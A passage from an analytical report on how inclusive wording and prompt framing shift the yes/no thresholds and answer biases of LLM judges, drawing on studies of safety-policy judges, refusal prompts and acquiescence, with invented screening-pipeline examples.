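The formulas assume that the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, which may not hold in real collections. If nearly every true positive is an angry complaint and all the borderline items are true negatives, a lower cut-off will add false positives without adding much recall. If recall stayed at 90% and the false positive rate rose to 13%, d′ would be 2.4. A modest fall in d′ therefore doesn't prove that the new wording confused the judge.

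A lower c can result from a lower threshold in the question's meaning or from a stronger preference for the word "yes". One way to tell these apart is to check which items changed, because a lower threshold would mainly affect borderline items, while a preference for "yes" can affect any item.

### Strict and lenient safety rules

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) ran the closest test of whether judges follow a change in threshold. They gave LLM judges records of AI agents' actions and a written safety policy, and asked whether each agent's behaviour was safe or unsafe. The policy listed six kinds of violation, such as assisting with fraud or sharing a user's data without permission. An "unsafe" verdict corresponds to a yes in a screening pipeline, because it means the judge found a violation.

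Each judge assessed 200 records under a strict policy and again under a lenient one. The two policies covered the same violations but set different thresholds.

| | Strict policy | Lenient policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical wording** | "must not", "any", "no exceptions" | "should avoid", "clearly and significantly", "where reasonable" |
| **Rule on user data** | "Sharing any user data with any third party is unsafe" without explicit permission for that exact recipient | Sharing is unsafe given "clear evidence that the user did not authorize the recipient", or if it causes significant harm |
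| **When in doubt** | Answer "unsafe" | Lean towards "safe" |

Switching from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 70.5% of the verdicts, and almost every change was from unsafe to safe. The last two columns below show the share that changed among 150 clear records and 50 ambiguous ones.

| Judge | Verdicts changed | Unsafe to safe | Safe to unsafe | Clear records | Ambiguous records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
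| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 141 | 0 | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 122 | 1 | 58.7% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | 118 | 0 | not reported | not reported |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 35.0% | 70 | 0 | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 32.0% | 64 | 0 | 31.3% | 34.0% |

GPT-5.6-sol was the only large, top-tier model in this group. The others are cheaper models of the kind developers often use for automated checks.

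Random instability can't explain such a one-sided shift. Repeating an identical prompt changed only between 0.7% and 6.8% of verdicts. In further tests with a second set of records and a differently structured policy, every change was again towards safe. The size of the shift was less stable. Claude-Haiku-4.5 changed 32% of its verdicts in the main test, 24% in a later rerun, and 45% under the second policy.

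The results for clear records are harder to reconcile with a simple threshold account. Each record had two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard. Weng and colleagues called a record clear if the labels agreed and ambiguous if they didn't, so by definition the human labels changed on all the ambiguous records and none of the clear ones. The judges changed their verdicts on a larger share of ambiguous records than of clear ones, but the difference was only 3 to 20 percentage points, and most of their changes were on clear records.

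Whenever a judge changed its verdict on a clear record, one of the two verdicts contradicted the human label. The human standards may have differed less than the two policies did, which would explain some of these changes. Even so, the judges' verdicts shifted well beyond the cases where a change of standard mattered to people.

The instruction for doubtful cases could be responsible for the shift. If a model treats many records as doubtful, including ones that people find easy, it would answer "unsafe" to all of them under the strict policy and "safe" under the lenient one. The experiment can't separate the effect of this instruction from that of "any", since the strict policy contained both. Weng and colleagues don't report recall and false positive rates under each policy, so we can't tell how much of the shift was in c and how much, if any, was in d′.

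### Smaller changes to the same policies

The same study tested a much milder change, closer to adding a phrase such as "at all". Another model rewrote the policy to weaken its obligations, for example by replacing "must not" with "should avoid". Two of the four cheaper judges changed their verdicts more often than under identical repeats, by 4.9 points for Claude-Haiku-4.5 and 6.1 points for Gemini-3-Flash. The other two showed no clear effect. A rewrite could also soften other words, such as turning "verified authorization" into a "reasonable indication" of it, so even this was not quite a one-phrase change.

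DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 70.5% of its verdicts when the whole policy became lenient, but the milder rewrite produced no more changes than running the same prompt again. Most of the lenient policy's effect must therefore have come from something other than the strength of the verbs.

The researchers also reworded the policy in ways that three people unanimously agreed had kept its meaning. Moving the exceptions to the front raised the share of verdicts that changed by up to 9.1 percentage points over the rate for repeats. Weng and colleagues conclude that judges react to changes in meaning and to mere rewording with "comparable strength", but their figures show that judges respond far more to a thorough change in strictness. The gap was smallest for Gemini-3-Flash, with 35% of verdicts changing under the full switch and an excess of 10.4 points under the most disruptive rewording, counting only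 the answers that the software could read.

If adding "at all" to a prompt produces a small shift towards yes, the phrase's meaning may not be the cause. When the researchers added details to the policy that had no bearing on the threshold, such as a version number and a review date, the four cheaper judges changed 43 of 800 verdicts, 35 of them from safe to unsafe. The added details may have made the policy look more official and therefore stricter.

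### Instructions to refuse

The best evidence that wording affects c more than d′ comes from a different kind of decision, whether to refuse a request. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) studied how 13 models responded to safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. They treated unsafe requests as positives and refusals as "yes" answers.

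The prompts came in eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly where possible or refusing requests that could enable harm. Each family had vague versions, explicit versions that stated conditions, and explicit versions that also included a rule for uncertain cases, such as refusing by default.

The researchers measured the prompts' influence with partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains after excluding what the other factors explain. The prompt family had a value of 0.286 for c and 0.080 for d′. The average c was 0.553 with the "answer" prompts and 0.302 with the "refuse" prompts, and c was lower with the "refuse" prompts for all 13 models. Differences in d′ were smaller and varied from model to model.

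For a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the study's average, such a change in c would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe requests from 4% to 7%.

More detailed instructions had a similar effect. The average c fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.435 with explicit ones, and to 0.363 when the prompt also had a rule for uncertain cases. The corresponding d′ values (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41) showed no statistically significant difference, so the added detail mainly made models readier to refuse, not better at telling the two kinds of request apart. This makes it more plausible that the rule for uncertain cases contributed heavily to the strict-to-lenient results.

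The choice of model usually mattered much more than the wording of the prompt. Its partial eta squared was 0.914 for d′ and 0.942 for c.

Refusals differ from screening labels because a model can recognise that a request is unsafe and still respond with safer advice or a question, which this analysis counted as a no. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, sorted most of the responses into refusals and other categories. A person who checked 105 responses from the three frontier models (GPT-6-Astra, Claude-Opus-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro) agreed with only 69% of the final labels. The evidence on these three models is especially thin because each received only 28 to 30 requests, while the ten open-weight models (whose trained parameters are public) received 850.

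### When the question stays the same

A judge's criterion can also move when the question's threshold doesn't. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open-weight models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Each model was tested before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Some prompts stated that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study were written by AI. This changed how likely an "AI" answer was to be correct without changing what counted as AI-written.

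Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved c in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards answering "AI". In the other 24, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text whatever the stated share, so c could not move. d′ changed by 0.14 on average, with no consistent direction. The change in d′ was not always negligible, but in the 14 comparisons where neither condition had nearly uniform answers, c moved reliably every time and d′ only three times. A pilot test of "at all" could likewise find no effect if the judge already says yes to almost everything, or no to almost everything, even though the phrase would matter in another collection.

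Laubrock also compared the size of the shift with that of an ideal observer, who would use the stated AI share as the probability that a text is by an AI. Raising that share from 20% to 80% raises the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. Before post-training, models raised their odds of answering "AI" by a factor of about 1.2 to 4. After post-training, five of the six models overshot, with factors from about 39 to more than 50,000, partly because post-trained models were more extreme in all their preferences. Naming the human share first roughly halved the shift in log-odds for one model.

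These results are relevant to "at all" because the phrase may hint that the expected answer is no, much like a vague statement that positives are rare. If assistants overreact to such hints as they do to stated percentages, the hint could offset much of the drop in the threshold. Nobody knows whether they do, since a hint in the grammar is much subtler than a percentage.

The text before a question can also matter. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) asked models whether worked solutions to maths problems contained an error, so reporting an error counted as a yes. Some prompts began with a finished exchange in which the model had checked and repaired a different solution. Others began with an exchange of similar length in which it had only restated a problem. The question about the new solution was the same in both.

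The earlier repair made models less likely to report errors in correct solutions. In all 15 combinations of three models and five wordings, false positive rates were 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with the restating exchange.

To calculate c and d′, the researchers also tested solutions that did contain errors, and compared the repair context with no earlier exchange. In one test of Ministral-3-14B, the false positive rate fell from 69.1% to 62.6% and recall fell from 96.9% to 95.7%. By the formulas above, c rose from −1.18 to −1.02, while d′ barely changed, from 1.37 to 1.40. c rose in all 15 combinations, and 13 of the increases remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. No change in d′ remained significant, but the test for d′ was only half as sensitive, so it could have missed a small improvement.

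This matters for pipelines that screen several items in one conversation, because the answer to one item may affect the next. If the wording and the layout of the conversation change at the same time, nobody can tell which one changed the model's threshold.

In this case, the shift towards fewer reported errors improved Ministral's results, because the model had been flagging far too many correct solutions. One of the researchers examined 50 of its false positives from the condition without an earlier exchange and found that 41 were simply wrong, rather than defensible under a stricter reading. Whether inclusive wording helps or harms a pipeline likewise depends on how strict the judge's threshold for a yes was to begin with.

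### One added sentence

Before their main experiment, Mazaheri and Mazaheri ran a test that was closer to adding a phrase. They added one sentence to the prompt, which said that such solutions "very rarely contain subtle errors" and that reviewers face more criticism for raising harmless issues than for missing errors. False positive rates fell by 13.9 points for Ministral-3-14B, 4.1 for Qwen3.6-27B and 1.8 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, though the last change was not statistically significant.

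This sentence contained much more information than "at all" does. It included a claim about the base rate and a warning about the consequences of one kind of mistake, but it did not change what counted as an error. Its effect is evidence that a short addition can matter, but not that an inclusive phrase would have a similar effect.

Models responded just as unevenly to other sentences. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B barely responded to the sentence urging leniency, but one urging strictness raised its false positive rate by 12.3 points, and a plain restatement of the task raised it by 6.8. Two Gemma models didn't respond clearly to any of the three sentences, and the researchers left them out of the main experiment. The findings about earlier repairs therefore apply to models that had already responded to framing. In one of the excluded models, an earlier repair slightly increased false positives.

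### When "any" makes a judge stricter

An inclusive word can also reduce the number of yeses if it appears in the conditions for a no. The longest prompt in the exam-marking experiment by Vaugrante and Hagendorff included the rule "Any wrong or missing sub-answer → FALSE". Here "any" makes a single wrong or missing sub-answer enough for a no. Under the same prompt, one critical error also made a whole response false, even if the final answer looked plausible.

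These rules fit the earlier finding that false positives fell from 81.3% of errors under the shortest prompt to 52.4% under this one. Nine of the ten models became stricter, but the two prompts differed in too many other ways to tell how much "any" contributed.

The 28.9-point drop also corresponds to a small change in verdicts. A judge with the average accuracy of 96.5% makes 21 errors on 600 answers. About 17 would be false positives under the shortest prompt and 11 under the longest, while misses would rise from about four to ten. Switching between levels of detail changed only 2.5% of verdicts on average. Such a shift matters when comparing error types, but it would hardly change this pipeline's positive rate.

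Vaugrante and Hagendorff define "leniency" as the share of errors that are false positives. In the headphone example, 45 of the judge's 55 errors were false positives, or 82%. That makes the judge very lenient by their measure, even though its c of 0.18 means that it leans slightly towards no. It made more false positives than misses only because the collection contained nine times as many negatives as positives. The comparison between prompts is still fair, since every judge marked the same 600 answers, but one can't compare the percentages across collections with different base rates.

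The model again mattered more than the prompt. On 124 answers, at least 90% but not all of the combinations of model, prompt and reasoning setting agreed. GPT-5.5's errors on these answers were all misses, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's were all false positives. The amount of reasoning before answering did not significantly change the balance between misses and false positives.

### From strict rules to "at all"

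No published study appears to isolate the effect of "at all", "in any way" or "any", although doing so would require only two prompts and a labelled collection.

All five judges in the strict-to-lenient test gave more "unsafe" verdicts when the policy required less evidence for them, and all 13 models in the refusal study had a lower criterion (c) when the prompt favoured refusing. Given these results, it is reasonable to expect inclusive wording to lower a judge's criterion, raising both recall and the false positive rate, unless the wording strongly hints that the expected answer is no. There is little reason to expect it to make a judge better at telling positives from negatives.

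The size of the effect is much harder to predict. The 70.5% figure came from replacing an entire policy, including its rule for doubtful cases, so it would be a poor estimate of the effect of adding two words. Softening "must not" changed at most about 6% of verdicts beyond the rate for repeats, which is a better guide to the effect of a small wording change. The effect also depends on the collection. That softening might have changed more verdicts in a collection with more borderline items, and adding "at all" might have almost no effect in a collection with none.

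The extra yeses also may not all be borderline items. In the strict-to-lenient test, judges changed between 30% and 68% of their verdicts on records that people labeled the same way under both standards. If "at all" has even a weak version of that effect, some of the new yeses will be items that don't have the property to any degree. The phrase's meaning can't justify those answers, so they would have to have another cause, such as a bias toward the word "yes".

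## Whether models say yes whatever the question

Survey researchers have long known about acquiescence, people's tendency "to endorse any assertion made in a question, regardless of its content". That definition comes from the survey methodologist Jon Krosnick, who in 1999 put the size of the effect at around 10%, according to *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025). If models have the same tendency, a judge could say yes to some messages that contain no criticism of the headphones.

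There are several explanations for acquiescence in people. Some don't like to contradict whoever wrote the question. Others make little effort, and agreeing is easier than thinking of an objection. People also tend to look first for reasons a statement might be true, so someone who stops early will have found only those. Bhatt and Ivanova, in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (2025), also consider whether people say yes because it is the more common answer in the language they hear. That explanation would apply most directly to models, since they learn from text.

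### Asking the reverse question

Acquiescence and a lower threshold for what counts as criticism both produce more yeses to the question "Does this message criticise the product at all?" Acquiescence also produces more yeses to the reverse question, "Is this message completely free of criticism of the product?", while a lower threshold produces fewer. A consistent judge says yes to exactly one of the two questions for each message, so its total number of yeses equals the number of messages. The table uses invented counts for the headphone maker's 1,000 messages.

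| | Yes to the question | Yes to its reverse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original wording** | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |
| **Lower threshold** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| **More acquiescence** | 200 | 930 | 1,130 |

If the inclusive wording only lowers the threshold, the answers for the 65 extra messages change from no to yes on the original question and from yes to no on the reversed one. If it causes acquiescence, the judge also answers yes more often to the reversed question, and gives contradictory answers on at least 130 messages. A total of fewer than 1,000 yes answers across the two questions would mean that the judge is biased towards "no".

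The test only works if the two questions are exact opposites. "Is this message free of criticism in any way?" isn't the opposite of "Does this message criticise the product in any way?", because a message that praises the sound and complains about the cable could get a yes to both. The opposite problem occurs with "Is this good?" and "Is this bad?", since something mediocre deserves a no to both. A model that gave those answers would seem biased toward "no" when it was only being strict about both claims.

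### Early tests on models

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models for acquiescence and four other biases seen in survey respondents. It found no consistent human-like pattern across the five biases, and even typing errors that don't affect people's answers changed the models' answers.

The results for acquiescence alone were less negative. The researchers took 176 survey questions with two options, such as whether the country was more united or more divided than before the pandemic, and turned the first option into a leading question: "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now...?" Six models then chose that option more often, one chose it less often, and two showed no significant change. But "wouldn't you agree" is much more leading than the wording of a typical screening question, and the researchers didn't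 ask the reverse questions.

Braun avoided this problem by testing several forms of each question on five models. A neutral form offered two options, such as "valid" and "void" for a contract clause. Other forms asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed. The items came from seven tasks in English, one in German and one in Polish. Braun concluded that the models leaned towards "no" in English, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing, and found no clear pattern in German or Polish. All the texts were legal documents, and Braun used only one prompt for each form, so the results may not hold for other material or phrasings.

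Braun's conclusion about English also has a problem. Braun compared the number of noes under each form with the number of times the model chose the second option under the neutral form. This makes sense for "Do you agree?", where a no stands for the second option. But a no to "Do you disagree?" stands for the first option, so those noes should have been compared with the number of first-option choices. The table converts Braun's English counts into percentages of the 3,394 items.

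| Model | First option, neutral form | Yes to "Is it...?" | Yes to "Do you agree...?" | Yes to "Do you disagree...?" | Average of agree and disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 57% | 49% |

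A consistent model would average 50% in the last column. Four of the five models answered yes too often across the pair, and GPT-4o was close to 50%. The average was above 50% for all five models in Polish and for two in German.

The models rejected the first option more often than they did with the neutral form, saying "no" when asked whether they agreed and "yes" when asked whether they disagreed. This could be partly because the neutral form always listed that option first, which might have led the models to choose it more often. Braun's data show that the form of a question matters a great deal, but they aren't good evidence of a general preference for the word "no".

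### Fourteen judges and their contradictions

*When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 LLM judges on questions closer to those used in screening. Each judge assessed the same items twice, once with a positive question such as "is the following TEXT toxic?" and once with a negated version, such as whether the text was non-toxic. Other tasks were to judge whether answers were true, whether sentences were grammatical, and whether a response gave usable help with a prohibited goal. The judges had to reason step by step before answering.

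Every judge gave contradictory answers on some items. The most consistent, GPT-5-mini, did so on 5.69% of items on average across the four tasks. Randomness explains little of this, because GPT-5-mini's answers differed on only 0.8% of items when the researchers ran identical prompts three times.

Hwang and colleagues also gave each judge an acquiescence score. Their main text says that they "mean-center" it, which could suggest that a score of zero is the average of the 14 judges. In fact their formula subtracts 50%, and the published scores don't average zero. This makes the score more useful, because a consistent judge says yes to exactly half of the questions in the reversed pairs, however many of the texts are toxic. The score is half the difference between two shares:

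score = (share of items with yes to both − share with no to both) / 2

With this formula and the published rates of contradiction, one can estimate the two shares.

| Judge | Acquiescence score (points) | Yes to both | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +2.41 | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.83 | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5 | −1.38 | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −18.22 | 11% | 48% |

All four Llama models leaned towards yes and all four OpenAI models towards no, while the six Qwen models were split. The leans were small, at most about 3.5 points, except in Qwen 2.5 3B. A judge can score near zero and still be unreliable. Llama 3.2 1B contradicted itself on about two thirds of items, but it scored +0.19 because its double yeses and double noes almost cancelled out.

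Borderline items probably caused some of the contradictions. For example, GPT-5 judged a response that described a violent video game. It said yes when asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, citing specific design elements. It also said yes when asked whether the response avoided concrete guidance, reasoning that the description was high-level and generic. Both reasons are plausible for a partly concrete response, so the contradiction may come more from where the judge set the threshold for "concrete" than from a tendency to answer yes.

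### Strict judges and judges that prefer "no"

A judge that rarely says yes may require strong evidence or may be biased toward the word "no". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) separated these explanations. Its questions describe a state, such as a very dry room, and a tool, such as a humidifier, and ask whether using the tool is a wise choice. A rule scores how much closer the tool would bring the state to normal, from −3 to +3, and yes is correct for any score above zero. Exactly half of the 1,880 questions should get a yes.

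For each model, the researchers fitted a curve to its answers and found the score at which the model was equally likely to say yes or no. This score, τ, should be near zero. A positive τ means the model says yes too rarely. The researchers then asked each question in three reversed wordings, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", and recoded the answers so that a no counted as favouring the tool.

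A strict judge should be reluctant to favour the tool under either wording. A judge that prefers the word "no" will reject the tool when asked whether it is wise, but favour it when asked whether it is a mistake. The two crossing points can therefore be written as:

τ(wise) = τ_d + b

τ(mistake) = τ_d − b

Here τ_d is the model's threshold on the evidence, and b is its answer-word bias, a preference for "yes" or "no" that persists when the question is reversed. A positive b means the model prefers "no". τ_d is the average of the two crossing points, and b is half their difference.

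| Model | Yes to "wise" | τ, original wording | Threshold τ_d | Answer-word bias b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 20% | +2.56 | −0.86 | +3.42 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | +2.62 | +2.04 | +0.58 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 25% | +2.50 | +2.80 | −0.30 |

These three models are almost indistinguishable on the original question, but for different reasons. GLM-4-32B mostly answers "no" whichever way the question is asked, while the other two favour the tool only when the evidence is strong.

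Of the 16 models tested, GLM-4-32B and three sizes of Qwen3.5 strongly preferred "no". The other 12 remained strict after the researchers removed the answer-word bias. Nine of them leaned slightly towards "yes", including Llama-3.3-70B and all the Gemma models, so the original question had made these nine look a little less strict than they were.

"Mistake" isn't the exact opposite of "wise", since a pointless but harmless action is neither, but this can't explain the four strong cases. More than a third of the questions described tools that would make things worse, yet these models called the tool a mistake in only 9% to 26% of the reversed questions, with one exception at 43%. The exact values of τ_d and b are less reliable than their signs, because the reversed questions gave noisier results and some models did not reach a 50% chance of saying yes at any score.

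The researchers also ran the method on a model that can't have this preference because it returns a probability instead of a word. The estimated b was −0.20 with a margin of 0.24, a range that includes zero, so the method didn't find a preference.

The same study complicates the earlier evidence about the criterion, a judge's readiness to say yes. The researchers trained four models to favour using the tools more often, and the criterion moved in all four. When they reversed the questions, most of the shift changed direction, so the training had mainly made the models say "yes" more. A change in the criterion under a single yes/no wording therefore doesn't by itself show that a judge has changed what it accepts as evidence.

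### The word "yes" and the act of agreeing

Acquiescence in people is a tendency to agree, whether or not they use the word "yes". In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested whether models favour the word itself or agreement. Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered questions about moral dilemmas, such as whether they approved or opposed sacrificing one person to save others. The experiment varied which answer came first in the prompt and sometimes replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. If a model still favours the affirmative answer when the labels are letters, the word "yes" can't be the reason.

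Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a total bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to +1, where zero means no bias. Huang's method attributed −0.70 of this to the answer word and −0.21 to the order of the options. When the labels were letters, the model showed no clear preference for or against agreeing.

GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had the reverse pattern. Its lean under yes/no questions was −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero, but with lettered answers it favoured agreement by +0.42. A bias against the word "yes" may have been cancelling its tendency to agree. Claude Sonnet 5 also favoured agreement when the answers were lettered. Someone who tests a judge with yes/no questions and then switches the pipeline to lettered answers could therefore introduce a bias that the test didn't detect.

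These effects are likely to be larger for moral dilemmas than for screening. When a model doesn't strongly favor either answer to a dilemma, the format of the question can easily change its answer. In screening, a text such as an angry complaint about headphones gives the model good reason to say yes under any format.

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, October 2026) extended this work to eight models and six languages. The models read short stories and answered pairs of questions, such as whether what someone did was wrong and whether it was right. Under plain yes/no questions, all 48 combinations of model and language leaned towards "no". The lean, measured as half the gap between the two wordings, averaged −0.11. At that average, a model that otherwise considered an act wrong half the time would say yes to each question, "Was it wrong?" and "Was it right?", in 39% of cases.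 The lean was weakest in GPT-6 luna and GPT-6.1 sol (−0.05) and strongest in Qwen3.8-27B (−0.19).

Some of those "no" answers could be reasonable, since an act can be neither right nor wrong, and a person can neither support nor oppose it. The lean towards "no" was larger for stories about acceptable behaviour than for clear violations, as one would expect if models were reluctant to call ordinary acts "right". When the models had to choose between two lettered statements, they leaned by 0.08 towards the one that used the question's term. A general tendency to disagree would have pushed them towards the other statement.

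The direction of a model's bias can also change with the material. Claude Sonnet 5 leaned slightly towards "yes" in the moral dilemmas and slightly towards "no" in these stories.

The multilingual study also found that a yes to a negative question can be ambiguous. If someone asks "Do you not agree?", an English speaker who disagrees may answer either yes or no. Huang and colleagues found that the first word of the reply conflicted with the meaning of the whole sentence in 31.3% of replies to negative questions and 3.3% of replies to plain ones. This is a reason to reverse a screening question by changing its content, as in "free of criticism", rather than by inserting "not". One of the negated questions in Hwang and colleagues' test asked whether an answer was "not truthful", so some of the apparent contradictions on that task may be misunderstandings about what "yes" meant.

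### Adjusting the probabilities of yes and no

Bhatt and Ivanova tried to remove the preference by arithmetic in 16 open models from four families. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so researchers with access to these probabilities can compare "yes" and "no" directly. The study used two sets of simple questions, and in each set the correct answer was yes half the time. One set covered general knowledge, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. In the other, each question followed a sentence of context. For example, after a sentence saying that Chao is making Yan's job easier, the question was whether Chao is helping Yan.

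All four model families leaned towards "yes" on the general-knowledge questions when the prompt had no instructions or examples. Three of the four leaned towards "no" on the questions with context. Adding an instruction and two examples reduced the bias in three families. Models trained to follow instructions were less biased on average than the versions without that training.

The researchers first measured how likely the model was to produce "yes" or "no" without a question, and subtracted that preference. This often overcorrected, and in one condition it reversed the average bias, leaving it about as large in the opposite direction. Their second correction used answers to sample questions from the same set. They calculated the average gap between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", then shifted the scores of new questions to close that gap. This removed 91% to 106% of the average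 bias (anything above 100% is a slight overcorrection) and raised average accuracy by 1% to 7% in relative terms.

The second correction relies on half of the correct answers being yes. In the headphone example only 10% are, so a judge should favour "no" on average. Closing the gap would remove that justified preference along with any bias, and could push the positive rate far above the base rate. Using the method for screening would require estimating the correction on a sample with reference labels and equal numbers of positives and negatives. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every provider offers.

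Bhatt and Ivanova argue that if yes-saying came from patterns in language, models should show it as consistently as people do. They take the mixed results as a sign that yes-saying in people has mainly social causes. The argument is suggestive, but the text models learn from may have a different mix of yeses and noes than the speech people hear.

### Whether it could explain extra yeses

A constant preference for "yes" can't easily explain why the positive rate rises after someone adds "at all" to a question, because the same preference was present under the plain wording. For a preference for "yes" to explain the rise, the phrase would have to strengthen it. No one appears to have tested this by asking screening questions and their reversed versions, both with and without inclusive wording.

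A constant preference for "yes" could still magnify the effect of a lower threshold, because it changes the chance of a yes most when the two answers are about equally likely. Suppose the preference adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a yes. If the chance of a yes would otherwise be 5%, the preference raises it to 8%. If "at all" brings that chance to 50%, the preference raises it to 62%. A preference for "no" of the same size would lower the 50% to 38%, hiding some of the phrase's effect.

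Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-2-27B and Mistral-Small-24B seem the most likely to give extra yeses through acquiescence. All three leaned towards "yes" in Dong and colleagues' reversed questions and in the agree and disagree forms of Braun's English test. Llama-3.3-70B also did so in Hwang and colleagues' test, but its score there was only 2.4 points. If "at all" raised its positive rate by ten points, a lower threshold would be a more likely explanation than acquiescence.

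Acquiescence is a poor explanation for the behaviour of the OpenAI models in these tests, and of Qwen3.5 and GLM-4-32B, because they were roughly neutral or leaned towards "no". GLM-4-32B and Qwen3.5 could respond unusually weakly to inclusive wording, because they would still answer "no" to some of the borderline cases that the phrase is meant to include. The newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models also leaned towards "no" in the multilingual study, but that study tested moral judgments, and the direction of the lean has changed too often between tasks to assume it would be the same in a screening prompt.

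## What a lower threshold does to a pipeline's counts

When positives are rare, a lower threshold can greatly increase the number of items a pipeline keeps while adding few that its owner wanted. Suppose a collection of 10,000 documents contains 200 true positives, 9,000 clear negatives, and 800 borderline items that count as negatives under the intended definition. A model screens it twice, first with a plain question and then with an inclusive one.

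| | Documents | Yes to the plain question | Yes to the inclusive question |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True positives** | 200 | 180 (90%) | 196 (98%) |
| **Borderline items** | 800 | 80 (10%) | 560 (70%) |
| **Clear negatives** | 9,000 | 90 (1%) | 180 (2%) |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 350 | 936 |

The inclusive question produces 586 more yeses, but only 16 of them are true positives. Each extra true positive comes with about 36 extra false positives.

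| | Plain question | Inclusive question |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 98% |
| False positive rate | 1.7% | 7.6% |
| Precision | 51% | 21% |
| Positive rate | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| d′ | 3.39 | 3.49 |
| c | 0.42 | −0.31 |

The model's ability to sort the documents (d′) barely changes, but the fall in c shows that it says yes much more readily. With the inclusive wording, using the uncorrected positive rate to estimate the base rate would give 9.4%, when the true rate is 2%. The plain question also overestimates the base rate, but by much less.

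If the definition included the borderline items, the collection would contain 1,000 positives, and the inclusive question would raise recall from 26% to 76% and precision from 74% to 81%.

### How the share of borderline items changes the result

Suppose the true rate stays at 2% and the model answers each type of document as before, but the share of borderline items varies.

| Borderline share | Positive rate, plain | Positive rate, inclusive | Precision, plain | Precision, inclusive |
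|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 65% | 50% |
| 2% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 61% | 37% |
| 8% | 3.5% | 9.4% | 51% | 21% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 17.5% | 39% | 11% |

Each additional percentage point of borderline items adds 0.09 points to the positive rate under the plain question and 0.68 under the inclusive one. The inclusive question therefore distorts comparisons between sources with different shares of borderline items. If two forums both have a true rate of 2%, but 2% of posts are borderline in one and 20% in the other, the inclusive question makes the property look more than three times as common in the second.

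The wording can reverse the ranking of two forums. Suppose Forum A has 4% true positives and 2% borderline posts, while Forum B has 2% true positives and 8% borderline posts. The plain question gives positive rates of 4.7% for A and 3.5% for B, which is the right order. The inclusive question gives 7.2% for A and 9.4% for B.

In the table above, the inclusive question's false positive rate is 3.4% when 2% of items are borderline and 15.9% when 20% are. An error rate measured in one collection may therefore be badly wrong for another. Medical researchers call a similar problem the spectrum effect, which *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes as variation in a test's performance between settings.

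Real collections can contain many contested items. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) separately labelled the same 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Their agreement rates imply that they split two to one on 2% of the texts when looking for negative campaigning and on 70% when looking for emotive rhetoric. The median across the studies was about 21%, and in all but one the share was above the 8% in the invented collection. A split doesn't prove that a text is borderline, since one reader may have made a mistake, and the three had not trained together on the task.

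The researchers also gave the texts to 13 models. In the seven studies where people agreed more, the models' average agreement with one reader was about 0.89 when the other two readers agreed and 0.66 when they split. Small prompt changes also affected most models significantly more on texts that had divided people. This supports the idea that wording matters most for borderline items, although the prompt changes didn't specifically test inclusive phrases.

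Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when the definition leaves some items ambiguous. The lower end counts all of those items as noes, and the upper end counts them all as yeses. If every other label were correct, the range for the invented collection would be 2% to 10%. The plain question's estimate of 3.5% is near the bottom of that range and the inclusive question's 9.4% near the top.

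### Adding a stricter second stage

A pipeline can keep the high recall of an inclusive question by passing only its yeses to a stricter second stage. Overall recall is then the first stage's recall multiplied by the share of the remaining true positives that the second stage keeps.

The table shows several possible pipelines for the invented collection. The perfect reader is a person who applies the intended definition without mistakes.

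| Pipeline | Documents checked again | Final yeses | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question only | 0 | 350 | 90% | 51% |
| Inclusive question only | 0 | 936 | 98% | 21% |
| Inclusive, then plain, with independent errors | 936 | 234 | 88% | 75% |
| Inclusive, then plain, with overlapping errors | 936 | 350 | 90% | 51% |
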